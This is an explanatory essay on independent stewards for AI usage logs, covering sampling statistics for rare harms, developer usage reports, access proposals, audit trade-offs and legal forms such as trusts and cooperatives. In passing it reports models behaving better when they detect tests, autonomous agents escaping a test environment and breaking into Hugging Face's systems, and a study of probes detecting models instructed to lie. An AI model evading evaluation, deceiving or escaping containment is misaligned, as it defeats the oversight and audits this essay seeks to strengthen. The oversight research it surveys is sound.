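# Independent Stewards for AI Usage Data

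## AI usage logs and why monitoring needs records from many users

Companies that run AI systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini keep usage logs, which record what people send to the systems, what the systems answer or do, and when. The companies hold nearly all the logs, use them to run and improve their products, and decide what anyone else learns from them. So a regulator who wants to know how often a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, or a researcher who suspects that last month's update made it worse, depends on the company they are examining.

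One response is a steward, a body that decides on others' behalf who may use data and for what. It might be a data trust, whose trustees owe legally enforceable duties to beneficiaries or to a purpose. It might also be a member-owned cooperative or some other institution. Whether a steward could fill this role for AI depends a good deal on what the logs contain and who needs them.

### What a log contains

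Engineers use "log" more narrowly. The *Observability primer* from OpenTelemetry, an open standard for monitoring software, defines a log as a timestamped message from a component of a system. A trace follows one request through every service that handles it, and consists of spans, each covering a single unit of work. A metric is a number aggregated over a period, such as an error rate. *OpenAI's Telemetry* (Asimov's Addendum, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an AI system for the week's developments in quantum computing. The trace would show the system splitting the question into two web searches, dropping duplicate sources and preparing an answer with citations. A log entry might record that one safety filter fired, and a metric might give the average delay across all users that day. A usage log in the broad sense draws on both logs and traces, because it has to include what the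 system did between question and answer.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, a draft standard for AI products, lists the model that the application requested, the model that responded, identifiers for the conversation and the agent, the agent's version, and counts of tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). A system records the messages themselves only if someone switches that field on, and OpenTelemetry warns that they are likely to contain personal data. In its example, a user asks about the weather in Paris, the model calls a weather tool, and the model turns the result, "rainy, 57°F", into a sentence. With message content switched off, an auditor would learn that a model had run and how many tokens it had used, but not that anyone had asked about the weather. A promise to hand over "telemetry" may therefore give auditors very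 little useful information if it doesn't cover message content.

The intermediate steps matter more as people give AI longer tasks. In the June edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) compared sessions that produced a blog post or article. The median session had 13 rounds of back-and-forth in Anthropic's chat products but only one human prompt in Claude Code, its coding agent, so nearly everything worth auditing in that Claude Code session is what the agent did on its own.

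Users can obtain some of this material themselves. Asimov's Addendum describes its writer's personal ChatGPT export, which contained conversations, images, identifiers and thumbs-up ratings, but none of the statistics that the company computes from them. Asking ChatGPT was not a reliable substitute, since it reported 24 active days and the export showed 29.

### Record-level and aggregate data

Record-level data are individual conversations or events, while aggregate data are counts, rates or summaries computed from many users' records. Aggregates are much safer to share, and developers can protect them further with methods such as differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much one person's data can change a published result. But whoever computes an aggregate has already chosen the question it can be used to answer.

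In *We Need Google Trends for AI*, Marsh (2026) describes how limited data access hindered research on chatbots and the 2024 state elections in Germany. Microsoft agreed to supply counts of prompts containing certain election terms, mostly by month. The counts rose from 2,000–4,000 prompts per state in August to over 6,000 in September, so people were turning to the chatbot as the vote approached. But the researchers could not tell what people were asking, and they could not refine their request after seeing the first numbers.

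Aggregates can also be wrong in ways that only the records would reveal. In spring 2026, Anthropic let three outside research groups ask questions about samples of Claude conversations. Claude read each conversation, and the researchers saw only categories and percentages. A badly worded question can sort conversations into misleading categories, and Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) concedes that such errors are hard to catch when no one can read the underlying conversations. Anthropic withdrew one question from the Oxford group's results because it strongly suspected this had happened, according to its *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026).

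Record-level data have the opposite limitation. The Center for Humane Technology, an advocacy group that advised the Raine family's lawyers, discusses the case of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old who died by suicide in 2025 after months of using ChatGPT. The court filings show how he went from using it for homework to confiding in it, which no monthly count could have shown, but they cannot show how many other users have had similar conversations.

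### What only many records can show

Marsh argues that monitoring needs usage logs because sending test prompts to a chatbot and grading the replies doesn't show how often people send those prompts. A bad answer does little harm if nobody asks the question, but a prompt that goes wrong one time in a hundred is a serious risk if millions of people use it. The Center for Humane Technology adds that leading models can increasingly detect when they are being tested, and may behave better during tests.

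Rare harms are where numbers matter most. Suppose a harm occurs in a fraction p of all conversations and a researcher draws n of them at random. The chance that all n are free of it is (1 − p)^n. A researcher who finds no case can rule out, with 95% confidence, any p that would make this outcome less than 5% likely. Setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05 and solving gives

p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Take n = 24,521, the number of conversations that Guo, in *We still don’t know how people are really using AI*, gives for the AI Observatory, a collection assembled independently of the developers. If a harm never appeared in a random sample of that size, its rate would be below about 1.2 in 10,000. That sounds reassuring until one multiplies it out: in 1.2 billion conversations it still allows up to roughly 147,000 cases.

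When a sample contains no cases, the ceiling on how many could exist falls in proportion as the sample grows. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), a Stanford study carried out with Anthropic, used 249,834 randomly sampled Claude chats. Finding no cases in a sample of that size would lower the ceiling to about 14,400 per 1.2 billion interactions. *Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0* (Iscenko, Strand and colleagues, 2026) analysed 14,653,926 interactions, and finding no cases in that many would lower the ceiling to about 250.

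Drug-safety researchers use the same formula when a trial turns up no case of a suspected side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* tells reviewers to ask how thorough the search for side effects was. The same question applies to AI conversations, because if the person or program reading them catches only half the cases, the upper limit on the rate doubles. The formula also works for subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out, but n is then the size of the subgroup. If 1,000 of the conversations came from teenagers, finding no cases among them would rule out only rates above 3 in 1,000.

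All of this assumes random sampling, in which every conversation has the same chance of selection, independently of the others, but real collections don't meet that assumption. The AI Observatory's conversations came from about 5,000 people, and one person's chats tend to resemble each other, so it is more accurate to count people, which puts the limit at 6 in 10,000 users. A more serious problem is that they had all agreed to share their chats, and someone who is in crisis or planning a fraud seems unlikely to do that. Because a volunteer collection may systematically leave out such cases, 147,000 is not a ceiling for it. Drawing a random sample requires access to the full logs, which only the developer has at present.

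Detecting a change after a model update requires many conversations from both before and after the release. If an update doubles the rate of a failure from 1 to 2 in 10,000 conversations, samples of 10,000 from each period would be expected to contain one case before and two after, a difference that chance often produces. With 250,000 from each period, the expected counts are 25 and 50, a difference that chance would rarely produce. The records must also show which model answered. Anthropic's pilot included three groups, one of which was METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. Anthropic chose a sampling window for METR that covered time before and after a Claude release so that METR could compare usage.

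Even a large random sample can miss coordinated misuse. If 200 accounts each ask for one innocent-looking piece of a fraud, a sample of one conversation in a thousand will probably contain none of those requests. Finding the pattern requires searching the full logs with the links between accounts intact. Anthropic built its clustering tool, originally named Clio, partly to find patterns that nobody had thought to look for, and credits it with improving its safety measures. De-identification, the removal or alteration of details that could reveal who a record is about, makes such searches harder. Google replaced the identifiers in its ATLAS data with new ones that cannot be linked back to the wider logs. This protects privacy but makes a network of accounts very hard to trace from the released data.

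No single developer can see patterns across competing products. If one chatbot refuses a request, for example, the user may try another. Even comparing usage between companies is difficult. Iscenko and colleagues classify over 86% of interactions with Google's conversational AI as outside work, whereas Anthropic classes about 35% of Claude conversations as personal on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends. Part of that gap is probably real, but part must come from definitions, since Anthropic counts coursework separately. Separating the two effects would require running one classifier over both companies' logs.

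### What developers need and what auditors need

A developer needs live data on its own users because its staff have to notice an attack or a fault while it is happening. A sample that arrives three months later is no use for that. Staff also use logs to improve the product, sometimes by reading them. Ferreira (2026), in *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*, covered reports that OpenAI had hired hundreds of contractors to review chats, some containing personal information.

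An auditor can usually wait three months but needs complete data, meaning every conversation from a period, or a random sample that the auditor drew, with nothing removed by the company under examination. The Center for Humane Technology observes that under today's research partnerships, outsiders have to trust that the data they receive are accurate and complete, even where they suspect that the company would prefer to withhold troubling material. Users who have exported their own chats could provide a partial check by letting an auditor see whether those chats appear in the company's data. This would expose crude omissions, though probably not careful ones.

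### What developers publish now

Three large developers publish regular or substantial reports on usage, all as economic research. OpenAI's is called Signals, and *From asking to doing* (2026) added country-by-country figures in August, including the share of messages that involve images and other media (7.8% worldwide). The figures cover Free, Go, Plus and Pro accounts, which individuals generally manage; a separate series covers businesses. Automated classifiers sort the messages, and OpenAI gives regional breakdowns only where its privacy thresholds allow. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) released the data in *OpenAI Signals v3.0* under an open licence, so anyone may reanalyse them, but only within the categories already chosen.

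Anthropic's Economic Index now samples conversations every day, whereas each earlier edition used a seven-day sample. A classifier assigns each chat to one of more than 30 kinds of output, such as an explanation or a report. Anthropic says its methods had to change because chat transcripts "no longer fully capture how people are using AI".

Google's ATLAS covers two weeks in April 2026. Gemini models summarise the interactions, the pipeline groups the summaries into clusters, and Google's classifiers match the clusters to official US lists of occupations and household activities. ATLAS excludes Google Workspace, the AI Overviews in search, and the content of paid API traffic (requests from other companies' software). The pipeline discards the full text and applies a frequency threshold, releasing an item only if at least 10 different users produced it. This threshold protects individuals,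 but it also removes the rare events that a safety auditor is looking for. For example, a harm that affected nine people in the sample, once each, would correspond to about 740 cases in 1.2 billion interactions, and if it formed its own cluster, the pipeline would delete that cluster.

These reports cover real use on a far larger scale than any outside collection, but each company picks the products, categories and questions, which is a problem even if the figures are accurate. None of the three reports is designed to measure how often a model harms someone. Marsh argues that the companies thereby keep control of the framing, and quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying of its safety reports, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Anka Reuel, a Stanford doctoral researcher who co-leads the AI Observatory, told Guo that there is "no independent source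 to corroborate" what the companies release. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) rates developers from outside, with seven indicators on monitoring after release, but it rates how much they disclose and does not check the disclosures against the logs.

### Who could hold the logs

A steward would be of little use if the developer still controlled what data it held, who could access them or what it published. Any such control amounts to developer capture, and how easily this happens depends partly on where the data are stored.

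Under sole custody, one body has the only copy of the data. Developers have sole custody of most usage logs today. In practice a steward cannot replace the developer's operating copy, although in principle no arrangement would be more independent than sole custody by a steward. A chatbot answers a follow-up message by feeding the earlier messages back into the model, so the developer's servers need the history within moments. Systems that block abusive accounts and users who reopen old chats also need it quickly. A steward could store everything and give the developer instant access, but then the developer would still effectively have the data, and every fault at the steward would interrupt the service. The developer could also still see the conversations after the archive moved, because its own machines process them.

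Under copy custody, the steward holds a copy of the logs and the developer keeps its own. Researchers can then ask new questions without telling the company, and the company cannot quietly withdraw old records. The drawback is that a second store of very private text could be stolen or subpoenaed. Because the copy comes from the developer, the steward must also find a way to show that it is complete.

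With query access, the data stay where they are and approved users receive only the answers to their questions. The US drug regulator's Sentinel system uses this approach for health records, which never leave hospitals and insurers. Anthropic's 2026 pilot also used query access, but with no steward between the company and the researchers. Its contracts protected the researchers by leaving them free to publish unwelcome findings and limiting Anthropic's review to privacy, misuse, confidential information and accuracy. But Anthropic chose the groups, ran every query on its own servers and had the final say on which results to share. It removed or redacted under 4% of the categories in each study, but the redacted material described how users had got around its safeguards, which a safety auditor would particularly want to see.

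Both arrangements also depend on the developer being able to read what it stores. OpenAI has said its long-term plans include encrypting ChatGPT messages on the user's device, so that even the company could not access private conversations. If that happens, a steward would have to get those conversations from the users.

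## Proposals for independent access to AI usage data

Most proposals leave usage logs with the developer and change who may query them. A few instead collect conversations directly from users. *Grounding AI Policy* (Nicholas, 2024), written for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US digital-rights group, described three routes: chats donated by users, reports by companies, and direct access to the logs for researchers. In 2025 Asimov's Addendum suggested that developers give overseers a telemetry feed. In August 2026 the Center for Humane Technology proposed a query system shared by several developers and a repository of donated chats. That September, Marsh called for a public tool like Google Trends, which shows how often people search for a term. Public AI's *The Life of a Chat* describes a chat service that asks its users whether researchers may see their conversations.

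| Proposal | Who holds the data | Who asks the questions | What the developer must agree to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donated chats (Nicholas; Center for Humane Technology) | Researchers or a repository | Researchers | Nothing, unless donations pass through a tool that the developer builds |
| Company reports (Nicholas) | The developer | The developer, with advice from outside experts | Publishing statistics on high-risk uses |
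| Direct access (Nicholas) | The developer, and sometimes researchers | Researchers | Sharing logs or running researchers' queries |
| Shared query framework (Center for Humane Technology) | Each developer | Researchers | Joining a common system with its competitors |
| Public trends tool (Marsh) | The developer | Anyone | Publishing figures on topics that outsiders choose |
| Telemetry endpoint (Asimov's Addendum) | The developer | Regulators and auditors | Exposing part of its live system data |
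| Opt-in chat service (Public AI) | The chat service | Vetted researchers, and anyone for the public part | Running its model for the service, or letting the service run a copy |

None of these designs gives the logs to a data trust or a cooperative. The donation repository is the most compatible with either, because the Center for Humane Technology wants it to be independent but has not said who would run it.

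### The three routes of 2024

When Nicholas wrote, no major AI company had publicly shared chat logs with outside researchers, although companies did let outsiders attack their products to find flaws.

How much control the developer keeps over donated chats depends on the method. A company that builds an interface to pass chats to researchers decides what to include, and could share users' prompts but leave out the model's answers. Companies have a harder time restricting users' downloads of their own chats, since EU and Californian privacy laws give people a right to take their data elsewhere. But the download option is often hard to find in an app's settings, and users may hand over more than they meant to. Of the five chatbots that Nicholas compared, only ChatGPT offered downloads at the time. A browser extension that copies chats from the screen needs no help from the company, but its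 makers have to keep up with website redesigns and may be sued.

Nicholas wanted figures on high-risk areas such as health care and education, with experts in those fields advising on what to include. The economic reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now publish do not quite match that proposal.

Researchers would learn the most from direct access, but Nicholas was least sure about it. Technical protections such as differential privacy might not reduce the risk to users enough to justify allowing it. Developers also have a commercial reason to refuse. Nicholas cites a team at UC Berkeley that used 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that people had posted to train Meta's LLaMA model for about $300. The resulting model reached roughly 90% of GPT-4's performance. A large store of logs would therefore be valuable to competitors, and a steward would have to keep them out as well as thieves.

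Even complete logs may not reveal a user's intent. A request for an email chasing an unpaid bill could come from a fraudster or from someone dreading an awkward conversation, and the chat might look the same in both cases. Nicholas also limited the proposals to popular consumer chatbots. Many of the same companies let some business customers opt out of having their data stored, so there would be no logs from those customers to share. When people run an openly released model on their own machines, there may be no central body that could keep logs.

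### The German election request

Marsh's proposal grew out of an attempt to get data by asking for it. In 2024 Marsh worked with AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group, on chatbots and three German state elections. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Large Language Models Continue To Be Unreliable Concerning Elections*, the team wrote 817 prompts and collected 598,717 answers from models made by Microsoft, Google and OpenAI. The team did not know whether voters ever typed similar prompts.

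AlgorithmWatch asked all three companies how often certain election terms appeared in users' prompts. It based the request on Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act, the EU law that lets approved researchers request internal data from large platforms. That article was not yet fully in operation, and the companies could refuse. Google expressed interest, but AlgorithmWatch reports usage data only from Microsoft, which it calls "the one company who worked with us".

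Besides the monthly counts, Microsoft supplied figures for the four days around each election, which showed a spike of a few thousand queries each time. AlgorithmWatch could not tell whether these people were deciding how to vote or looking up the result. The monthly counts did not settle this either. Thuringia and Saxony voted on 1 September, so the rise from August to September need not mean that voters there consulted the chatbot before voting. Data from a later request, about the 2025 federal election, showed many more prompts mentioning the far-right AfD than any other party, which could reflect support, alarm or curiosity.

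The team also had little chance to refine its request. AlgorithmWatch later drew on the experience in its response to the European Commission's consultation on data access.

The rest of the study shows why the missing data mattered. When the team queried Google's Gemini through its developer interface, 45% of the answers were inaccurate before the first two elections and 60% before the third, in Brandenburg. Few ordinary users would have seen those answers, because the browser version of Gemini was extremely effective at blocking election questions. Nicholas had used the same block as an example of a decision that nobody outside could judge. It may have prevented misinformation or kept people from useful information, and which effect was larger depends on how many people were asking and what they wanted to know.

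Microsoft Copilot's safeguards blocked about 35% of the team's questions in August and about 80% after AlgorithmWatch reported its findings. They worked much less well for questions about parties and candidates, in some cases blocking only 2%. This gap is serious if voters mostly ask about candidates, but much less so if they mostly ask about polling dates.

A trends tool would help auditors write realistic prompts. If it offered daily figures and unlimited searches, it would also remove the two worst problems with Microsoft's data. However, the developer would still compute the figures, and the tool would be less useful for studying harms without an obvious vocabulary. Researchers could easily count mentions of "AfD", but someone in a mental-health crisis may never use a word that a researcher would think to search for.

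### Shared queries, telemetry and opt-in chats

The Center for Humane Technology would prefer data from the companies, because it covers an enormous number of real users of the latest models. Researchers who want this data now need contacts inside the company, get one-off access for a limited time, and may hesitate to publish unflattering findings. Under a shared framework, developers would jointly build one system that lets researchers query all of their logs. The group cites the US drug regulator's Sentinel system as a precedent.

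Compared with separate deals, a common system could ease a company's worry that it will suffer for giving access to its logs when its rivals don't. It would also let researchers run one classifier over several companies' logs. But the plan depends on developers being willing to take part, and the group has not said who would check that the logs behind the answers were complete.

Researchers want much more than counts from such a system. The group's early list includes the transcripts themselves, a way to follow one anonymous user across many sessions, and whether features such as memory were switched on. The group also suggests linking chats to demographics, health scores or measures of loneliness. Someone studying whether a chatbot makes lonely people lonelier would need most of that, but each added detail also makes the user easier to identify.

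The group proposes the donation repository as a fallback in case the companies refuse to cooperate. Users would click a button to send their chats to trusted researchers, after using tools to remove identifying details. Developers could not veto studies, but volunteers may differ from other users. One reader objected that neither plan would capture how AI affects children, and suggested working with schools. The objection seems stronger against donation, because company logs contain some teenagers' chats, as the Raine case showed.

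Asimov's Addendum proposes giving overseers access to data that companies already collect for their own purposes. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers are expected to monitor their models. The post suggests that a company could meet this obligation by offering parts of its telemetry through a secure endpoint, a connection that lets an overseer see only selected data. This would require little extra work from the company. A regulator could also infer what the company is trying to achieve from what it tracks, since a developer that closely tracks the length of conversations may end up optimising for time spent on the product. Records of safety filters would show whether the promised safeguards run in practice.

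If the developer picks which parts to expose, a regulator sees only the measures that the developer is comfortable with. Filter records are also incomplete, because they list only the conversations that a filter caught. Auditors could find the ones it missed only by reading, or having software read, a sample of conversations that triggered no filter.

Public AI's design separates the company that makes the model from the organisation that keeps the chats. People use a website that passes their prompts to models from various AI operators, which run either on the operator's computers or on Public AI's own. The service stores the chat history. By default nobody outside the service can read the chats, but staff may read them to run the service or to investigate security and legal problems. Users can choose to let vetted research partners analyse their chats without publishing them. Separately,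 they can use an option called the Data Flywheel to add particular chats to a public repository under a licence they select.

This gives users finer control than a single consent box, and a model developer cannot block research on chats that the service holds. However, Public AI decides which researchers to admit. Its logs cover only people who chose this service and opted in, so researchers cannot use them to measure how often something happens on ChatGPT or Gemini. Users may delete their chats at any time, but this does not remove copies that others have already made from a public repository.

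### Evaluators inside the company and auditors outside it

Another approach is to use embedded evaluators, outside experts who work within a developer and see much more than the public does. Marsh notes that Anthropic's Dario Amodei favours such arrangements, and the company announced one with the consultancy Accenture in September 2026. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes a trade-off between a few embedded evaluators with extensive access and a larger number of outside auditors with more independence but less access.

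Researchers who work on a company's premises can still have limited access. Goyal and colleagues describe the only external investigation conducted after autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. They could address seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

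*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving outside auditors deep access while preserving their independence. Auditors would interview staff and see non-public material such as model internals and governance records. For the most sensitive material, a few auditors could work on site under a strict confidentiality agreement, or an AI system could summarise what the company will not share directly. The company could correct factual errors in a report but not influence its conclusions.

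Much of the plan concerns the relationship between auditors and their clients. Brundage and colleagues call for auditors to disclose their financial ties, for waiting periods when people move between auditing and industry, and for standard terms that stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor. They also want alternatives to the usual arrangement, in which the company pays its auditor. A non-profit "auditor of auditors", similar to the US board that oversees the accountants of listed companies, could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. It would not need to hold any logs, but it would make it harder for a developer to choose a lenient auditor.

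One proposal grades audits on a four-level scale by how little the auditor has to take on trust. It recommends the first level, which matches the best current practice, as a baseline for all frontier developers. The leading companies should soon reach the second, which relies less on the companies' own statements. An auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at the fourth level. Neither the third nor the fourth is feasible yet, so even a good auditor with legitimate access may miss a determined attempt to hide something.

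This plan needs usage data because it calls for continuous monitoring. An audit can go out of date within days or weeks because the company changes the model or people start using it differently. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to lapse once its assumptions no longer hold, so someone has to keep monitoring how people use the model when a finding depends on it.

### How much access an audit needs

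Goyal and colleagues tested how an auditor's success depends on data, computing power, and access to the model's internals. Their data were queries put to a model and its responses, not the logs of real users. For each audit task, they trained a small neural network, called a probe, to act as the auditor, and varied its size, the number of queries it had, and what it could see. Access ranged from the model's final answer alone, through the numerical scores behind the answer, to the hidden layers, where the intermediate calculations take place.

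| Audit task | Models audited | Queries | Probe size (parameters) | What helped most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring a fairness gap | 1,650 small classifiers | 4–100 per estimate | 500–200,000 | More queries and a larger probe |
| Detecting substituted answers | 1,500 small classifiers | 1–1,400 per model | 500–100,000 | Access |
| Detecting lies | 4 language models (24–72 billion parameters) | 100–3,000 per model | 1,200–30,000 | Access to one hidden layer |

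The fairness gap is the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. Extra queries cut the average error of the estimate by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was reasonably large, whereas extra access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is calculated from the model's outputs, so an auditor who can collect enough of them has little need to examine the model's internals.

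In the second task, a simulated developer sometimes cheated by reporting the model's answer to a different input. The researchers scored detection on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A probe given only the final yes-or-no prediction scored about 0.5 regardless of the number of queries. Access to the raw score behind the prediction added 0.08 on average, access to the last hidden layer added 0.06, and access to the first hidden layer added 0.05.

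A steward that receives logs from a developer faces a related problem, since it has to trust that the answers it sees are the real ones. The comparison is loose because the models tested were tiny, with five inputs, and a conversation contains far more information than a single yes or no. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that more records will expose tampering.

The lie-detection task used full-size language models and transcripts from a research benchmark, in which the model was instructed either to answer truthfully or to deceive. Probes averaged 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no access to the hidden layers, 0.92 with only 100 transcripts and one hidden layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer. Access to more layers barely improved the scores. Mistral's model was an exception, since extra transcripts could make up for the missing access.

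The probes scored much lower on kinds of lies they had not been trained on. With full access and the most data, the average dropped from 0.99 to 0.67, and the probes for two of the models did no better than guessing on one kind of lie. More training data often made this worse, perhaps because the probes had learned the peculiarities of one kind of lie. An auditor who trains a detector on staged deception could therefore miss much of the deception in real conversations.

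Goyal and colleagues suggest that negotiators could use such results to trade one resource for another, for instance by accepting less access to a model in return for more queries. They name deployment logs as a resource the same method could test, but they have not run that test. It is still unknown how much access to a model a set of usage logs could replace.

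## Legal forms for a steward and their defences against developer control

A steward needs a legal form so that it can sign contracts, hold data and go to court if a developer breaks a promise. It could be a trust, a charity or other non-profit company, a cooperative, a committee that works under a contract, or a public body with its own statute. The choice determines who appoints the people in charge and who can hold them to their duties, but it has little effect on whether a developer must supply any data.

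### Six ways to control a steward

A developer does not need a seat on the board to capture a steward. It has six channels:

- It can choose the data, for example by leaving out the product that draws the most complaints.
- It can withdraw the data, or threaten to while the steward is considering an awkward study.
- It can provide so much of the funding that the steward cannot afford to lose it.
- It can appoint the people in charge, or hold a veto over them.
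- It can write the access rules so narrowly that its critics never qualify.
- It can control publication, perhaps by stretching a right to check papers for confidential information into a right to cut or delay them.

Removing one means of developer control is of little use if others remain. A developer with no say over publication can still cut off the data after the first critical paper. A steward that expects this may avoid critical studies without being asked, and no rule can forbid such caution.

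### How a trust works, and why data fit it badly

A settlor puts property into a trust and sets the terms, usually in a deed, and trustees then manage the property for the benefit of others, the beneficiaries. Element AI and Nesta's *Data Trusts*, a white paper based on a workshop in December 2018, describes the trustees' duties as loyalty, prudence and diligence, plus an obligation to take legal action on the beneficiaries' behalf. If someone alleges harm, the trustees have to show that they acted in the beneficiaries' best interests. A court can remove trustees who break their duties and order them to make good the loss.

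Once the trust exists, the settlor normally has no say in how the trustees run it, so a developer acting as settlor could not tell them to turn down a study. But the trust deed can reserve powers for the settlor, such as choosing new trustees, and a developer's lawyers would probably ask for some.

The beneficiaries of a trust must be identifiable. A chatbot's users would qualify, but an auditor looking for a fraud network would then be asking the trustees to help expose some of their own beneficiaries. A trust for public safety would avoid this conflict, but English law generally allows a trust for a purpose only if the purpose is charitable. The Attorney General and the charity regulator, rather than the users, would then enforce the trustees' duties.

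A more basic problem is that a trust needs property, and information generally isn't property. In the English case *Oxford v Moss* (1979), a student got hold of an exam paper in advance, and the court held that the student had not stolen the information in it because information could not be stolen. Two people can also hold the same information at once, and neither can easily find out what the other does with it. Element AI and Nesta contrast this with land, and cite the law professor Sylvie Delacroix and the computer scientist Neil Lawrence, who argue that owning data would at most give people access rights similar to water rights.

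Trustees of usage logs would therefore have to hold something other than the information itself. They could hold a developer's contractual promise to deliver logs every month, since the law does treat contractual rights as property. They could also hold the drives that store a copy, along with any copyright or database rights in it. Neither option would stop the developer from using its own copy as it likes, and the promise would give the trustees only the rights set out in the contract.

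The Open Data Institute's *Data trusts* records that Queen Mary University of London and two law firms, BPE Solicitors and Pinsent Masons, carried out the legal review for three data trust pilots run by the institute, a British non-profit. They concluded that a trust in the legal sense was not a suitable structure, and looked to contracts and companies instead. For the United States, *The Data Trust Solution to Data Sharing Problems* (Houser and Bagby, 2023) similarly treats a data trust as a set of contracts. An independent fiduciary, who has a legal duty of loyalty, would stand between the large technology companies and the people whose data they hold.

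### A trust over users' rights

Delacroix and Lawrence avoid the property problem by basing their "bottom-up" trust on the rights that people already have over their data. Users are both settlors and beneficiaries. A ChatGPT user who joined such a trust would authorise its trustees to request her chats from OpenAI, pass them to researchers the trust approves, and demand deletion if anyone broke the terms. People could choose among many such trusts, some of which might accept only safety research while others might allow commercial use.

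A company can ignore one unhappy user more easily than trustees who act for a million. According to a white paper by Element AI and Nesta, a trust works only if people can set it up easily, the data is secure, and the trustees have the power to compel deletion and to move data elsewhere on their members' behalf. The white paper notes that EU law only partly supports the power to compel deletion.

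The power to move data is also limited. Under the GDPR, the EU's main privacy law, people can transfer the personal data they "provided" to a company. This clearly covers a user's prompts but less clearly the model's answers, and an auditor needs both. Members also keep their individual rights and cannot waive them, so they can leave whenever they like. This becomes awkward when several people contributed to one record, as in a group chat, and only one leaves.

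Element AI and Nesta also ask who would pay if the trustees caused damage. They suggest compulsory insurance, which data licensing fees or the state could finance. A trust that served only safety researchers would probably earn little from licensing. The trustees' bargaining power also depends on a very large membership, which a new trust will not have.

### Non-profit companies and cooperatives

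A charity or non-profit company is a legal person, so it avoids the property puzzle and can own servers and copies of the data, employ staff and sue. Its directors owe their duties to the organisation and its purpose, not to individual users. Enforcement usually falls to a regulator or an attorney general, who may also supervise thousands of other charities.

Many non-profits have an asset lock, which stops owners and insiders from taking the organisation's assets for themselves but does not necessarily stop the organisation from selling them. Britain's community interest companies, for instance, can sell an asset at full market value as long as the money stays in the company. A steward of this kind could lawfully sell its archive of chats to an AI developer and spend the proceeds on research. To prevent that, its founders would have to ban data sales separately in its constitution.

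An asset lock does not stop a developer from controlling appointments to the steward's board. The members of a non-profit company can normally replace its directors, so a developer that was the only member would control the board. Safer designs let several outside bodies, such as universities and consumer groups, appoint the directors, and set fixed terms so that no one can dismiss a director for approving an unwelcome study.

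In a cooperative, the members elect the board and usually have one vote each, however much data or money they contribute. The Swiss health-data cooperative MIDATA works this way. If the members are users, the board answers to the people whose chats the cooperative holds, and a developer cannot buy more votes. The developer could still encourage its staff and supporters to join, and in a large cooperative where few members vote, an organised minority could win an election.

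A data cooperative's members might also vote to give up their ownership if a developer made a good enough offer. In the 1990s the members of several British building societies, which were mutually owned lenders, voted to turn them into banks and received shares or cash. This risk is a reason to combine the voting structure with an asset lock and a ban on selling data. If the members are themselves developers, equal votes prevent the largest from dominating the others, but the companies as a group still control the body that is supposed to monitor them.

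### Contracts and statutes

A contract with an access committee is the quickest arrangement to set up. The developer keeps the logs, or gives a copy to a university, and agrees to let the committee decide who may use them. The contract can specify which fields the developer supplies, how many days it has to review a paper, and who settles disputes.

Normally only the parties to a contract can enforce it. An informal committee may be unable to sue, so a university or a non-profit has to sign on its behalf, and the researchers need their own rights under the contract to object when the developer delays their work. Courts usually award money for a broken contract, but damages are hard to calculate for research that never happened. A well-drafted agreement would therefore provide for other remedies, such as an order to deliver the data or a copy that a third party releases if the developer defaults.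 Even with these remedies, a developer that dislikes the results can wait for the contract to expire.

A statute can give a public body powers that private founders cannot. Britain's Digital Economy Act 2017, for example, lets the UK Statistics Authority require all but small companies to hand over data it needs for official statistics. A statute can also set the terms on which board members serve, require publication, and fund the work through a levy. The Financial Conduct Authority raises its budget from fees on the British financial firms it regulates, and no firm can pay less because it dislikes a decision.

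If the steward is a state body, the risk of control shifts from the developer to the government. Ministers may choose the board, and a later parliament can cut the steward's powers. Some users would also find state access to their chats more alarming than the developer's existing access. A national law may be hard to enforce against a developer whose staff and servers are abroad.

### The EU's registered stewards

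The EU's Data Governance Act, which has applied since September 2023, adds to the rules for these legal forms by regulating two kinds of organisation.

A data intermediation service connects people or companies that hold data with others who want to use it. The European Commission says that such a service may charge for this but may not sell the data or build its own products from it. The provider must keep the service legally separate from its other businesses, and may not base the price on whether a customer also buys its other services. As of May 2026, the Commission's register listed 33 services in eight countries, 22 of them in France and the Netherlands. Two of the French services have "DataTrust" in their names, but registration does not make a provider a trustee.

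A data altruism organisation collects data that people or companies give away for the public good. It must be non-profit and let people withdraw their consent, according to datos.gob.es (2026), the Spanish government's open-data portal. It must also be legally independent of any profit-making company, so a developer could not own one but could still donate most of its budget.

Hardly any organisations have registered under the EU's data altruism scheme. In March 2025 the European Commission's *Registre de l'UE des organisations altruistes en matière de données reconnues* listed only one, a Barcelona association called DATALOG that works mainly with data about cities. MLex's *Data-altruism rulebook dropped by EU Commission due to low uptake* (2025) reports that there was still only one two months later, and that the Commission dropped its plan to write a detailed rulebook. Uptake may be low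 partly because the reward is small. The Spanish government's *Data Altruism Organisations* describes registration as voluntary, and registered organisations gain the right to use an official title and logo. A steward of AI logs could copy DATALOG's secure environment, where researchers work with real data but cannot take them off the server.

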